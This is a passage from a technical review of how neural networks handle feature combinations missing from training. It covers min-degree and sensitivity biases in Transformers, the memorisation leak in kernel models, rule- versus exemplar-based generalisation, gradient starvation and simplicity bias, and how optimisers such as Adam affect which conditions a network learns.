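Leakage also depends on the details of the Transformer. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers with causal attention, in which each element can draw only on itself and earlier ones, to compute the product of two inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. Without position embeddings (learned vectors that mark where each element stands), leakage was 0.55 when the fixed input came first of 16, 0.47 when it came last, and 0.15 or less in six other placements. With position embeddings, the highest leakage among the same eight placements was 0.17.

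Transformers may be biased towards functions of low sensitivity rather than low degree. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes to that input that would alter the output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised Transformers favour low-sensitivity functions, and reports that this bias persists after training. In the examples above, the min-degree interpolators for the product and the majority vote also have lower average sensitivity than the true rules once their scores are converted to yes-or-no answers, so those experiments cannot distinguish the two biases.

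Conjunctions could distinguish a bias towards low degree from a bias towards low sensitivity. Averaged over all cells, "red and square" and "square" both have sensitivity 1, so a low-sensitivity bias gives no reason to drop the colour condition. A rule with three conditions has an average sensitivity of 3/4, and dropping a condition raises it to 1. A low-sensitivity bias would therefore favour keeping the condition, as the Transformer did in the 20-bit experiment. This makes the prediction that a model will drop conditions less certain for Transformers than for random features models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the role of degree by proving that Transformers can generalise well on low-degree functions, but the proof assumes an idealised learner biased towards flat regions of the loss.

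### Inputs with more than two values

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) tested inputs that can take more than two values. This matters for real pictures, which do not reach a network as a list of true and false conditions. A Transformer was trained on 15 inputs, each −1, 0 or 1, to output x1x2. In every training example, at least one of x1 and x2 was 1, so x1 + x2 − 1 fitted the data, just as it did with two-valued inputs.

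This time the Transformer did not learn that function. At a moderate learning rate, its output settled very close to

(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)/2,

which has degree 4. On these three values, the formula is the same as "take the smaller of x1 and x2". That is a simple rule to state but not a low-degree one, and it isn't the intended product either. When both inputs are −1, it gives −1, while the product is 1 and the min-degree interpolator gives −3. At a learning rate ten times smaller, the weights had not settled after six million steps, but their course also pointed away from the min-degree interpolator.

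Random features models can also depart from the pattern. Pushkin and colleagues trained them to output the constant 1 on data where x1 was always 1. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1. But when the activation is quadratic and each of the other inputs can take at least three values, the model tends toward (3 + 2x1)/5, which depends on x1 even though x1 never varied in training.

The bias still holds in some broader settings. Pushkin and colleagues prove it for random features with very small first-layer weights, polynomial activations and any real-valued inputs. They also prove it for inputs whose values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case. Neither setting closely resembles a standard image classifier, so for images the table of gaps is best used as a list of the combinations most worth testing.

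### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated several of the original tasks with five runs each. On the product of two inputs with one cell missing, a standard Transformer was right on 100% of the seen inputs and 0% of the unseen ones in every run. On the majority vote, it averaged 60% on unseen inputs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The min-degree interpolator would score 50%, so these figures are consistent with four runs learning the interpolator and one learning the true rule. The result can evidently depend on the random seed.

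To change which inputs the Transformer could easily combine, they then added a mask, a set of adjustable numbers that raises or lowers the attention between particular inputs. They started the mask from a hand-made pattern suited to each task, and accuracy on the unseen inputs rose to 100% for both the product and the majority vote. A random mask did not help, so the gain came from the pattern and not from the extra parameters. When they built the same pattern into the initial attention weights instead, accuracy on the unseen inputs stayed at 0% for the product because training erased the pattern.

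Abbe and colleagues had earlier supplied a different kind of information. For a target that summed three-way products around a ring of 15 inputs, they penalized any change in the output when the inputs swapped places, which reduced the error on the unseen domain from 8.14 to 0.95. In principle, a penalty like this would suit "red and square" well, because the rule treats its two conditions alike. The negative label of a red circle would then imply a negative label for a blue square. But someone has to tell the training procedure which inputs are the conditions, and in a picture "red" and "square" are not inputs that it could simply swap. The masks of Ma and colleagues have the same limitation.

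Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, explain why some such information is needed. They prove that no learning algorithm can succeed on every target when test inputs vary in directions that were constant in training. They also show that different architectures learn min-degree interpolators built from different basic functions, so a rule that is simple for one network may be complicated for another. In a simplified attention model with a separate embedding for each position, the weights that link two positions unused in training stay at zero. If the model instead has one weight for each distance between positions, training on early positions also sets weights that later positions use.

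Training labels sometimes contain indirect evidence about the missing combination. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers to predict how rows of binary cells change step by step. In the main test, a cell's next value depended on whether the number of "on" cells among itself and its two neighbours was odd. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld all direct feedback on one of them. The models predicted four steps ahead, so a wrong answer for the hidden pattern could cause errors at later steps, where they did receive feedback. Only 8 of 80 short runs recovered the missing answer, but 47 of 60 longer runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first.

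On a second rule, with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded when predicting several steps ahead, and none did when predicting only one. Gray also found mathematically that, for hidden patterns of this kind, two steps of data determined the missing answers but one step did not. An ordinary image classifier is like the one-step case because its answer for a blue square affects no other label, so training on the other three cells can never show that the answer is wrong.

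Chen and colleagues point out that having a few examples from a gap is fundamentally different from having none. In their example, a model trained only on three-digit sums may ignore every digit after the third, but a few five-digit sums force it to process them. Likewise, in the theory, which assumes a perfect fit to the training set, a single blue square in training is enough to exclude the rule "square". A real network may still treat a handful of blue squares as exceptions.

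## Adding up conditions versus memorising combinations

A network that treats a few blue squares as exceptions stores a value for each property, for example that squares tend to be positive, and a correction for one particular combination. The correction doesn't help with other combinations that were missing from training, so it matters how the network divides what it learns between the two. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld work out this division for kernel models, which are simple enough to solve with algebra, and then test the results on image classifiers.

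### Prediction by similarity

A kernel model scores a new input by comparing it with every training example. The kernel is a function K that measures how similar two inputs are. Training gives each example a coefficient, positive or negative, and the score is the weighted sum

f(x) = a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + … + an·K(x, xn).

A network is a kernel model if training changes only its output weights, as in the random features model of Abbe and colleagues. Two inputs are similar to the extent that they activate the same hidden units. Among the output weights that fit the labels, training again finds those with the smallest sum of squares.

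Ordinary training changes the hidden layers too, but Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a fixed kernel describes the training of an infinitely wide network. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the parameters of such a network barely move from their initial values, so its internal representations are practically frozen. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and call training that reshapes the representations rich. Lavie and colleagues note that networks used in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) reports that the lazy limit describes the predictions of rich networks poorly. A theorem about kernel models may therefore not hold for an ordinary image classifier and needs to be tested there.

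### A sum over familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components, such as colour or shape, they share. They call a representation with this property compositionally structured. For example, a red square is equally similar to a red circle and a blue square, and less similar to a blue circle. The simplest such representation is a list with a 1 or 0 for each value (red, blue, square, circle). An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this property from layer to layer.

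Real pictures don't satisfy this assumption exactly. It is meant to rule out generalisation that happens for other reasons, such as when the model represents two shapes similarly before training.

Under their main theorem, the score of any input is a sum of values, one for each part it shares with at least one training example. A part can be a single component or a combination of components. The proof splits the similarity between two inputs into an amount for each part they share. Two red squares, for example, get one amount for red, one for square, and an additional one for the pair. For each part of a new input, the proof then adds up the amounts from all training examples that contain that part. The total for "red" is the same for every red input, so it acts as a fixed value for red. A part that no training example contains has a total of zero.

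Suppose the training set has red squares, red circles and blue circles. The score of a red square is then

value(red) + value(square) + value(red square),

and the third term lets the model fit any label. For a blue square, there are only two terms, value(blue) and value(square), because the pair never occurred.

A model that can only add the values of single components can represent a conjunction, though not a rule such as "both red and square, or neither". It can give points for each true condition and set the threshold so that only both together pass it. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore count AND among the additive operations. But many different sums fit the training labels, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns.

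### The memorisation leak

Whether a classifier adds up conditions or memorises combinations depends on how strongly its representation encodes single components compared with whole combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld measure this as salience. For inputs with two components, S(1;2) is the salience of each component and S(2;2) is the salience of the pair. Because 2·S(1;2) + S(2;2) = 1, S(1;2) can be at most 0.5. The representation has no separate code for combinations when S(1;2) is 0.5, and encodes only combinations when it is 0, which makes the model a look-up table.

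They show the effect of salience with an addition task. Each component stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the two numbers. In one version, the training set contains every pair in which at least one number is 0. The model fits these pairs perfectly, but on all other pairs its output is the true sum multiplied by a factor

m = p·S(1;2) / (1 + (p − 2)·S(1;2)),

where p is how many numbers have this special role of appearing with every partner in training. The formula assumes that these numbers average zero, as do all the numbers together. Here p is 1. If S(1;2) is 0.4, then m = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so the model's output for 3 + 3 is 4. With four special numbers instead of one, m rises to 0.89. Only at S(1;2) = 0.5 is there no distortion at all.

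Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shrinkage a memorisation leak. It arises because training favours small weights, and splitting a value across several weights reduces their total squared size. One weight of 1 has a squared size of 1, whereas two weights of 1/2 have a total squared size of 1/2. When the representation has units for whole combinations, training therefore stores part of each target there, even if the single components could account for all of it. That part is missing when the combination is new.

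Depth makes the leak worse in random networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that with ReLU activations, the salience of the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

### Two models and one missing blue square

The same calculation works for "red and square" when blue squares, the B-only cell, are missing from training. The label is 1 for red squares and 0 for red circles and blue circles, and the model has no bias term (a constant added to every score). Two pictures from the same cell have similarity 1, two that share one property have similarity s, and two that share neither have similarity 0. With these values, s equals S(1;2).

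Training has to find three coefficients that reproduce the three labels:

- red square: (1 − s²)/(1 − 2s²)
- red circle: −s/(1 − 2s²)
- blue circle: s²/(1 − 2s²)

A blue square has similarity s to red squares, s to blue circles and 0 to red circles. Its score is therefore s times the sum of the first and third coefficients, which simplifies to s/(1 − 2s²). This is 1 when s = 0.5 and about 0.29 when s = 0.25. With a threshold of 1/2, the model with s = 0.5 labels the blue square positive, while the model with s = 0.25 correctly labels it negative.

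The theorem makes it possible to see where these scores come from.

| Part | Value at s = 0.5 | Value at s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Circle | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Red square, as a whole | 0 | 0.54 |
| Red circle, as a whole | 0 | −0.14 |
| Blue circle, as a whole | 0 | 0.04 |
| Score of the unseen blue square | 1 | 0.29 |

At s = 0.5, red and blue have the same value, so colour has no effect on the output. The model has dropped the colour condition, as the min-degree interpolator does for this gap. Any purely additive model must do the same, because its scores for the red square and the blue circle have the same sum as its scores for the red circle and the blue square. The first pair adds up to 1 and the red circle scores 0, so the blue square must score 1.

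At s = 0.25, more than half of the red square's score comes from its entry for the whole combination. The blue square scores low mainly because it has no such entry. Red has a higher value than blue, but the single values are not enough to apply the rule, because without its own entry the red square would score only 0.46, which is also below the threshold. The second model classifies the blue square correctly by matching whole combinations, without having learned that the shape must be red.

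With the same three training cells and the same similarities, getting the correct answer also depends on how the labels are coded and whether the model has a bias term. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, with a threshold of 0. The blue square's score becomes 2s²/(1 − 2s²), a formula that Lippl and Stachenfeld derive for the same layout of training cells. This is above 0 for every positive s, so the blue square is now labelled positive even at s = 0.25. If the labels stay 1 and 0 but the model has a bias term that training can set freely, the score is 1/(3 − 4s), which at s = 0.25 is exactly 1/2, a tie.

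In the original version, without a bias term, the label switches from correct to wrong at s ≈ 0.37. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) gives a typical weight of about 0.15 for the whole combination in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.43. The blue square would then score about 0.67. A shallow lazy network would probably drop the colour condition, while a very deep one could label the blue square correctly because it works like a look-up table.

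### Why a correct answer is ambiguous

A negative label for a held-out blue square has at least two explanations. The network may require both conditions, or it may give low scores to anything unfamiliar. Near misses are negative under a conjunctive rule, so low scores for unfamiliar inputs would also give them the correct label. If the intended rule had been "square", which fits the training labels equally well, the same trained network would have labelled the blue square incorrectly.

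A tester can learn more by also holding out some positives. Suppose red squares come in ten sizes, and the training set has no red squares in three of those sizes. A network that requires only red and square should accept the missing sizes, whereas one that matches whole pictures, including size, should give them low scores too. This test still doesn't detect a network that has stored "red square" as a single unit, regardless of size. With only two conditions, such a network behaves almost exactly like one that has learned the rule.

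Tests of abstraction in language learning have a similar weakness. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) examined a test meant to show whether a language model learns what a class of verbs has in common before it learns how each verb is used. They applied the test to simulated learners that estimate each verb only from its own examples and so cannot form class-level knowledge. One of these learners still met the test's criterion for abstraction, appearing to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. In another, the apparent order depended on how strongly single observations changed its estimates. These results concern the order of learning rather than performance on held-out combinations.

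### When most of the data fits a shortcut

The memorisation leak shrinks otherwise correct scores. Lippl and Stachenfeld also describe a shortcut bias, in which the model bases its sum on the wrong component. They study it using inputs with a context and two features. The first feature determines the label in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2.

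The test uses the nine feature pairs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The CD-3 version leaves all nine out of training, CD-2 leaves out four, and CD-1 leaves out one. In all three versions, every feature value still occurs in training with every context, so the model could solve the task with one value for each pairing of a context with its relevant feature.

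In CD-3, however, the gap makes the context a good predictor of the category. Context 1 occurs with 27 feature pairs in training, and in 18 of them the first feature indicates category 1. Predicting category 1 whenever the context is 1 is therefore right two thirds of the time, as is predicting category 2 whenever the context is 2. A kernel model can use this shortcut and memorise the remaining third as whole combinations. The shortcut is always wrong on the test inputs. It fits only 9/16 of the training data in CD-2, and only 18/35 in CD-1, barely better than chance.

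On each version, every kernel model got either all of the test inputs right or none. Models succeeded on CD-3 only if their representation encoded pairs of components strongly relative to single ones, which depended on the network's depth and activation function. A much wider range of models succeeded on CD-2 and CD-1. The models that failed had large weights on the context and on the full three-part combination, as one would expect if they had learned a shortcut and memorised the exceptions.

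A classifier for "red and square" could fail in the same way. Suppose almost all squares in the training set are red. The model could give every square a high value and memorise the few blue squares as exceptions, identified by their size and position. It would then make no training errors but could still accept a blue square of a new size.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on ordinary networks, using inputs that combined images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Each image class stood for one component value, and they repeated the experiments ten times, shuffling which class stood for which value. They trained convolutional networks on the digits, and Vision Transformers and ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) on the photographs. Training sets had between 20,000 and 40,000 examples.

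A sum over familiar parts predicted the networks' average outputs on new combinations very well, even though nothing in these architectures forces them to add.

In the addition task, the outputs on new combinations were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the memorisation leak predicts. Larger training sets and placing the two digits further apart both moved the factor closer to 1. The effect of distance makes sense because a convolutional filter covers only a small area and can combine two digits only if they are close together. This effect was much weaker in the Vision Transformers. Convolutional networks with more fully connected layers at the end generalised worse, also as predicted.

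In the context task, all three kinds of network scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and below chance on CD-3. A network that had merely failed to learn the task would have been right about half the time on CD-3, so these networks were following a rule that was systematically wrong for those inputs. When the digits were closer together, the convolutional networks' accuracy on CD-3 rose towards 50%, but their accuracy on CD-1 and CD-2 tended to fall, so the rise on CD-3 probably reflects more memorising.

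The theory's quantitative predictions were less accurate. In the convolutional networks, S(1;2) changed substantially during training, so these networks were not in the lazy regime, and their shrinkage did not follow the formula exactly. Fully connected ReLU networks learned addition without any shrinkage when the special training values were −4 and 4, although the formula predicts some.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 existing models trained to represent properties such as shape and position separately. Sums of familiar parts again described the models' behaviour fairly well once averaged over many tasks, but S(1;2) did not predict which models generalised better. The evidence that networks tend to add is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular number predicts how well they generalise.

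Rich training lets networks go beyond sums. In one task, networks had to decide whether two items belonged to the same hidden group, including for pairs they had not met in training. Rich networks succeeded, while lazy ones failed, as the theorem requires. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) found a related difference when networks judged whether two symbols were identical. Rich networks reached high accuracy on entirely new symbols after training on far fewer symbols than lazy ones needed. But rich training doesn't remove shortcuts. Lippl and Stachenfeld's rich ReLU networks still failed on CD-3 because of the same context shortcut.

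### Rules and exemplars

Psychologists who study category learning draw a similar distinction. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new item with remembered ones on all their features. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) turns this distinction into a test for machine learning models, in which one of two features determines the label and the other is a distractor.

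Suppose the intended rule is simply "square", colour is the distractor, and the test uses blue squares. The design then has three training sets:

| Training set | Cells in training | Rule-based learner on blue squares | Exemplar-based learner on blue squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | red squares, blue circles | depends on which feature it prefers | depends on which feature it prefers |
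| Zero shot | red squares, red circles | positive | positive |
| Partial exposure | red squares, red circles, blue circles | positive | undecided |

In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape predict the label equally well. The accuracy on blue squares minus 0.5 measures what Dasgupta and colleagues call feature-level bias, a preference for one feature over the other. Their second measure is the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. For a purely rule-based learner, this difference is zero because the blue circles added in partial exposure fit the rule "square", so they don't change it. An exemplar-based learner's accuracy does change, because a blue square now resembles a negative example as much as a positive one.

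The kernel model shows the same drop. With labels 1 and −1 and s = 0.25, its score for a blue square is 0.33 after zero-shot training and 0.14 after partial exposure.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the measure on points in a plane, using models whose behaviour they knew in advance. Linear logistic regression scored as fully rule-based, and a similarity-based method scored as strongly exemplar-based. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones were more exemplar-based.

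They then trained a small recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the distractor. On reviews from the held-out cell, accuracy was 84% after zero-shot training but only 30.1% after partial exposure. It was even lower in the cue-conflict condition, at 19.7%. The word was thus much easier to learn than the sentiment, and a preference for the easier feature explains part of the drop between zero-shot training and partial exposure.

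The researchers trained ResNets of many sizes on photographs of faces, using six pairs of attributes, and could better separate the two biases. The drop was larger for pairs in which one attribute was easier to learn, but it remained when neither was easier. When the label was "male" and the test used blond men, a small ResNet classified 60% of them correctly after partial exposure. Removing a whole cell, all blond women, from its training set raised the figure to 75%.

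Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the drop is not just sensitivity to the correlation between distractor and label. As a control, they trained networks on other sets with the same correlation (0.58), and the drop nearly vanished. But by their formula, any other training set with this correlation must include some examples from the tested cell. The control shows that the correlation alone is a poor summary of the data, but it is weaker evidence about why the networks fail when the tested cell is empty.

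These results mean the opposite for a conjunctive rule. Partial exposure uses the same three cells, with the same labels, as training on "red and square" with blue squares missing. A rule-based learner labels the blue square positive, which is correct if the rule is "square" but ignores the colour condition if the rule is "red and square". If the intended rule for the reviews had been "the right sentiment and no mention of 'film'", the same outputs from the recurrent network would have been 69.9% accurate on the held-out cell instead of 30.1%. An exemplar-based learner is therefore less likely to accept the missing near miss, but it has not learned the condition any better.

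*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied the partial-exposure test to Transformers. When small Transformers learned the three cells through training, their generalization to the fourth was completely rule-based. When the examples appeared only in the input, as a list of items and labels before the question, the models chose each of the two candidate labels equally often. By the same reasoning as before, the trained Transformers would have dropped a condition if the rule had been conjunctive, which agrees with the min-degree experiments.

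A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based even with examples in its input, whereas one with 1 billion was almost entirely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn this tendency from language. As evidence, they trained a small Transformer on sequences that required rules, and it became rule-based in this setting.

However, trained Transformers don't always behave like rule-based learners. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained Transformers on arithmetic with two numbers. With a random split of the data, they easily reached 100% accuracy on test problems. When the paper removed a square block of neighbouring number pairs from training, leaving more than 95% of the data, accuracy fell inside the block. The random split had hidden this problem because every test case had close neighbours in the training set.

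Exceptions can also distort what a model learns about the parts. Cheng and Lippl trained models on a ranking of items, given as pairs such as "A beats B" and "B beats C", plus one pair that contradicted the order. In their kernel theory, the model learns a rank for each item and stores an extra response for each training pair. Because training favours small weights, the model fits the exception partly through its stored response and partly by shifting the ranks. This shift can reverse the predicted order of items on either side of the exception.

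The researchers found the predicted errors in small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models after training them on made-up sports results or poker hands. The models usually ordered new pairs correctly when both items came before the exception or both came after it, but they were systematically wrong on some pairs that spanned it. When the researchers trained only the output layer, strengthening the penalty on changes to its weights eventually pushed accuracy on the hardest of these pairs below chance. Such penalties are commonly used to discourage memorising, but here they made generalisation worse.

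## Why the easier condition is learned and the harder one dropped

In real pictures, one condition is usually easier to learn than the other, although the theories in the last two sections mostly treat colour and shape as equally easy. A network can tell red from blue by adding up pixel values, but it has to compare many pixels to tell a square from a circle. Gradient descent tends to learn the easier condition first. The network can soon predict most of the labels from that condition alone, which leaves very little gradient for learning the harder one.

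### How a learned condition uses up the gradient

Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. If the label y is 1 or −1 and f is the network's score, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf is the example's margin, which is large when the network is confidently right. Every gradient that the example sends to the weights contains the factor

1/(1 + e^(yf)).

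This factor is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.047 when it is 3, and 0.007 when it is 5. It doesn't matter which condition produced the margin. If a red square has a margin of 5 because it is red, the weights for shape get only about 1/75 as much gradient from it as they did at the start, other things being equal.

Suppose the training set has only red squares and blue circles, and colour changes the input three times as strongly as shape does. In a linear model, the weight for colour then grows three times as fast. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its input, so colour contributes nine times as much as shape. For a red circle, colour adds nine points to the score and shape subtracts one, so the model accepts it.

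A second layer makes the gap much wider. In the simplest two-layer model, each contribution is a product of two weights. Each weight speeds up the other's growth, so the contribution grows exponentially, and colour's growth rate is three times that of shape. If both contributions start at 0.001, shape's has reached only 0.017 when colour's reaches 5. By then the gradient has almost vanished, so shape's contribution stays near zero.

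A few near misses preserve some of the gradient towards the harder condition. Suppose half the examples are red squares, 0.5% are red circles, 0.5% are blue squares and the rest are blue circles. A model that uses only colour can't become fully confident that red shapes are positive, because one in 101 of them is negative. Its score for them settles near log(100), or 4.6. By then, the average gradient towards using shape is about a fiftieth of what it was at the start. Half of it comes from the red circles, although they are only one example in 200. The model could therefore still learn shape with enough training, but a flexible network might memorise the red circles first.

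### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation, which occurs when the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They also proved, under strong assumptions, that a small ReLU network reaches a given level of confidence sooner on classes that are more frequent or have larger inputs. They suggested that starvation could be beneficial, as a kind of Occam's razor that might help explain why networks generalise so well.

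*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and the training examples mix them.

Its simplest demonstration uses two classes of points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes. The network then uses only the horizontal coordinate, even though this boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

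Simplicity bias is a broader term for the tendency of networks to learn simple functions when more complex ones would fit as well or better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known test, by Shah and colleagues in 2020. Each input joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the input. All the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference.

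The training set in that test contains only examples where both conditions are true or both are false. If the intended rule were "a 0 and a car", every one of these networks would have ignored the car condition.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a one-layer network with two informative inputs. A single threshold on the simple input separates the classes. On the complex input, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the proof through the gradients, which move the simple input's weights steadily in one direction but fluctuate for the complex input's weights. As a result, the simple input has more influence on the output throughout training.

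In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain the same preference without reference to gradients. They compare a network to a program that compresses the training labels. The total compressed length is the length of the rule's description plus the length needed to describe whatever the rule fails to predict. A more complex rule reduces the total only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first, and the reduction in the second part grows with the amount of data.

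For the dataset above with 0.5% red circles, a rule that uses only colour leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty per label. If adding the shape condition takes 1,000 bits, it saves bits overall only with more than about 25,000 examples. The 1,000 figure is arbitrary, since nobody knows how many bits "square" takes in a real network. But the theory predicts that more data of the same kind can restore a dropped condition if the data include near misses. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark changed features in the order the theory predicts.

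### An XOR rule with a shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the whole process mathematically in a network that learns its own features. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.

Each example has d inputs, each either 1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two inputs differ (XOR). The third input is a spurious feature that agrees with the label on all but a share λ of the examples, which form the minority group. The other examples form the majority group. The remaining inputs are noise. The network has two layers with ReLU activations, and training changes both layers at once. Every batch contains new examples, so the network can't succeed by memorising.

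Training goes through three phases:

- Phase Ia is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the spurious input comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, every unit pushes the answer towards the spurious input.
- In phase Ib, the weight on the spurious input grows exponentially. The weights for XOR grow in the same way, but the constant push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d. Nothing is suppressing them yet. They are simply far behind, and by the end of this phase the spurious input decides nearly every answer.
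- Phase II takes up most of the training. The majority group now has large margins, so the spurious weight grows more slowly. The same margins shrink the growth of the XOR weights exponentially, and those weights stay close to their starting size.

By the end of training, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows, so it does much worse than chance on the minority. Without the spurious input, it would have learned XOR from roughly the same number of examples.

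The proof of phase II requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log(d) as d grows. If λ stays fixed, the margin from the spurious input levels off near log((1 − λ)/λ), for the same reason that the score for red shapes levelled off at 4.6. The minority examples then keep contributing to the gradient, and the network may still learn XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long the XOR weight takes to catch up with the spurious weight in an idealised model of a single hidden unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001 when the spurious weight has already levelled off, this takes about 18 units of time for λ = 0.1, 84 for λ = 0.01 and 570 for λ = 0.001. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several hidden units switched to XOR around step 500 while others kept the spurious feature, so the network contained both rules in separate units. There is no full proof yet for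 a fixed λ.

### From XOR to AND

Suppose a network is learning "red and square" and relies on colour. Colour then takes the place of the spurious input, and red circles are the minority group. The argument about margins applies almost unchanged. Once colour has given most examples a large margin, the gradient for shape depends on the share of red circles, so the network takes longer to learn shape when that share is smaller.

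The head start seen in XOR does not carry over to conjunctions. In XOR, neither input predicts the label alone, so a unit has to combine both before either is useful. Each condition in a conjunction correlates with the label by itself, so both get a strong, steady gradient from the first training step. If the conditions are equally easy, the network learns them together and neither holds back the other, which matches the tie that the degree theory predicts.

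So the theorem doesn't show that networks drop conditions from a conjunction. Something else must make a network favour one condition, and in pictures it is probably that one condition is easier to compute from pixels than the other. Redness is close to a sum of pixel values. No single pixel shows that a shape is a square, especially if the shape can appear anywhere, so learning to detect squares probably resembles learning XOR more than combining two known conditions does.

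Correlation also makes starvation easier to overlook. A network that drops a condition of an AND rule may lose only half a percentage point of accuracy, whereas one that drops a condition of an XOR rule performs at chance unless it can use a spurious feature instead.

### Changing the optimiser or the loss

Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. This should help a starved condition. In the additive model above, with only red squares and blue circles in training, steps of equal size would reduce colour's advantage from 9:1 to 3:1, but the model would still accept red circles.

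Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent and Adam in theory and in experiments in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their theoretical example has one cluster of negative points on the left and two clusters of positive points on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster and uses both coordinates. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate, whereas a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent one.

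These proofs use a loss whose slope is the same for every example throughout training. Every example keeps contributing to the gradient, so gradient starvation as described above can't occur. Gradient descent still doesn't learn to use the second coordinate, so starvation is only one cause of simplicity bias.

The experiments used the standard logistic loss. In one, each picture of a handwritten digit had a small coloured patch in the corner that predicted whether the digit was 0. In another, each input again joined a digit to a photograph, but the digit agreed with the label in only 95% of cases, while the photograph always did. In a third, the inputs were binary, a complex rule determined the label, and a simple feature correlated with it.

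| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit and photograph: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, after retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Yes-or-no inputs: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam also did better on the worst group in four standard benchmarks, two of pictures and two of text. But 14.2% is still well below chance for two classes. The third row shows that both networks had learned much more about the photographs than their outputs reflected. With SGD in particular, the hidden layers contained this information, but the output mostly followed the digit.

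Adam does not always help, as *Gradient Starvation* reports that switching to it left the straight boundary unchanged in a two-dimensional example. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that a preference for simple rules can improve accuracy on new data from the same source as the training set.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the newer optimiser Muon. In two-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. Spectral gradient descent learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. This removes one source of starvation, although the paper argues that networks often benefit from learning simple patterns first.

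Another approach is to stop margins from growing. *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores to keep the network from becoming so confident on any example that the example stops contributing to the gradient. With this penalty, the network in the two-dimensional example learned the curved boundary again.

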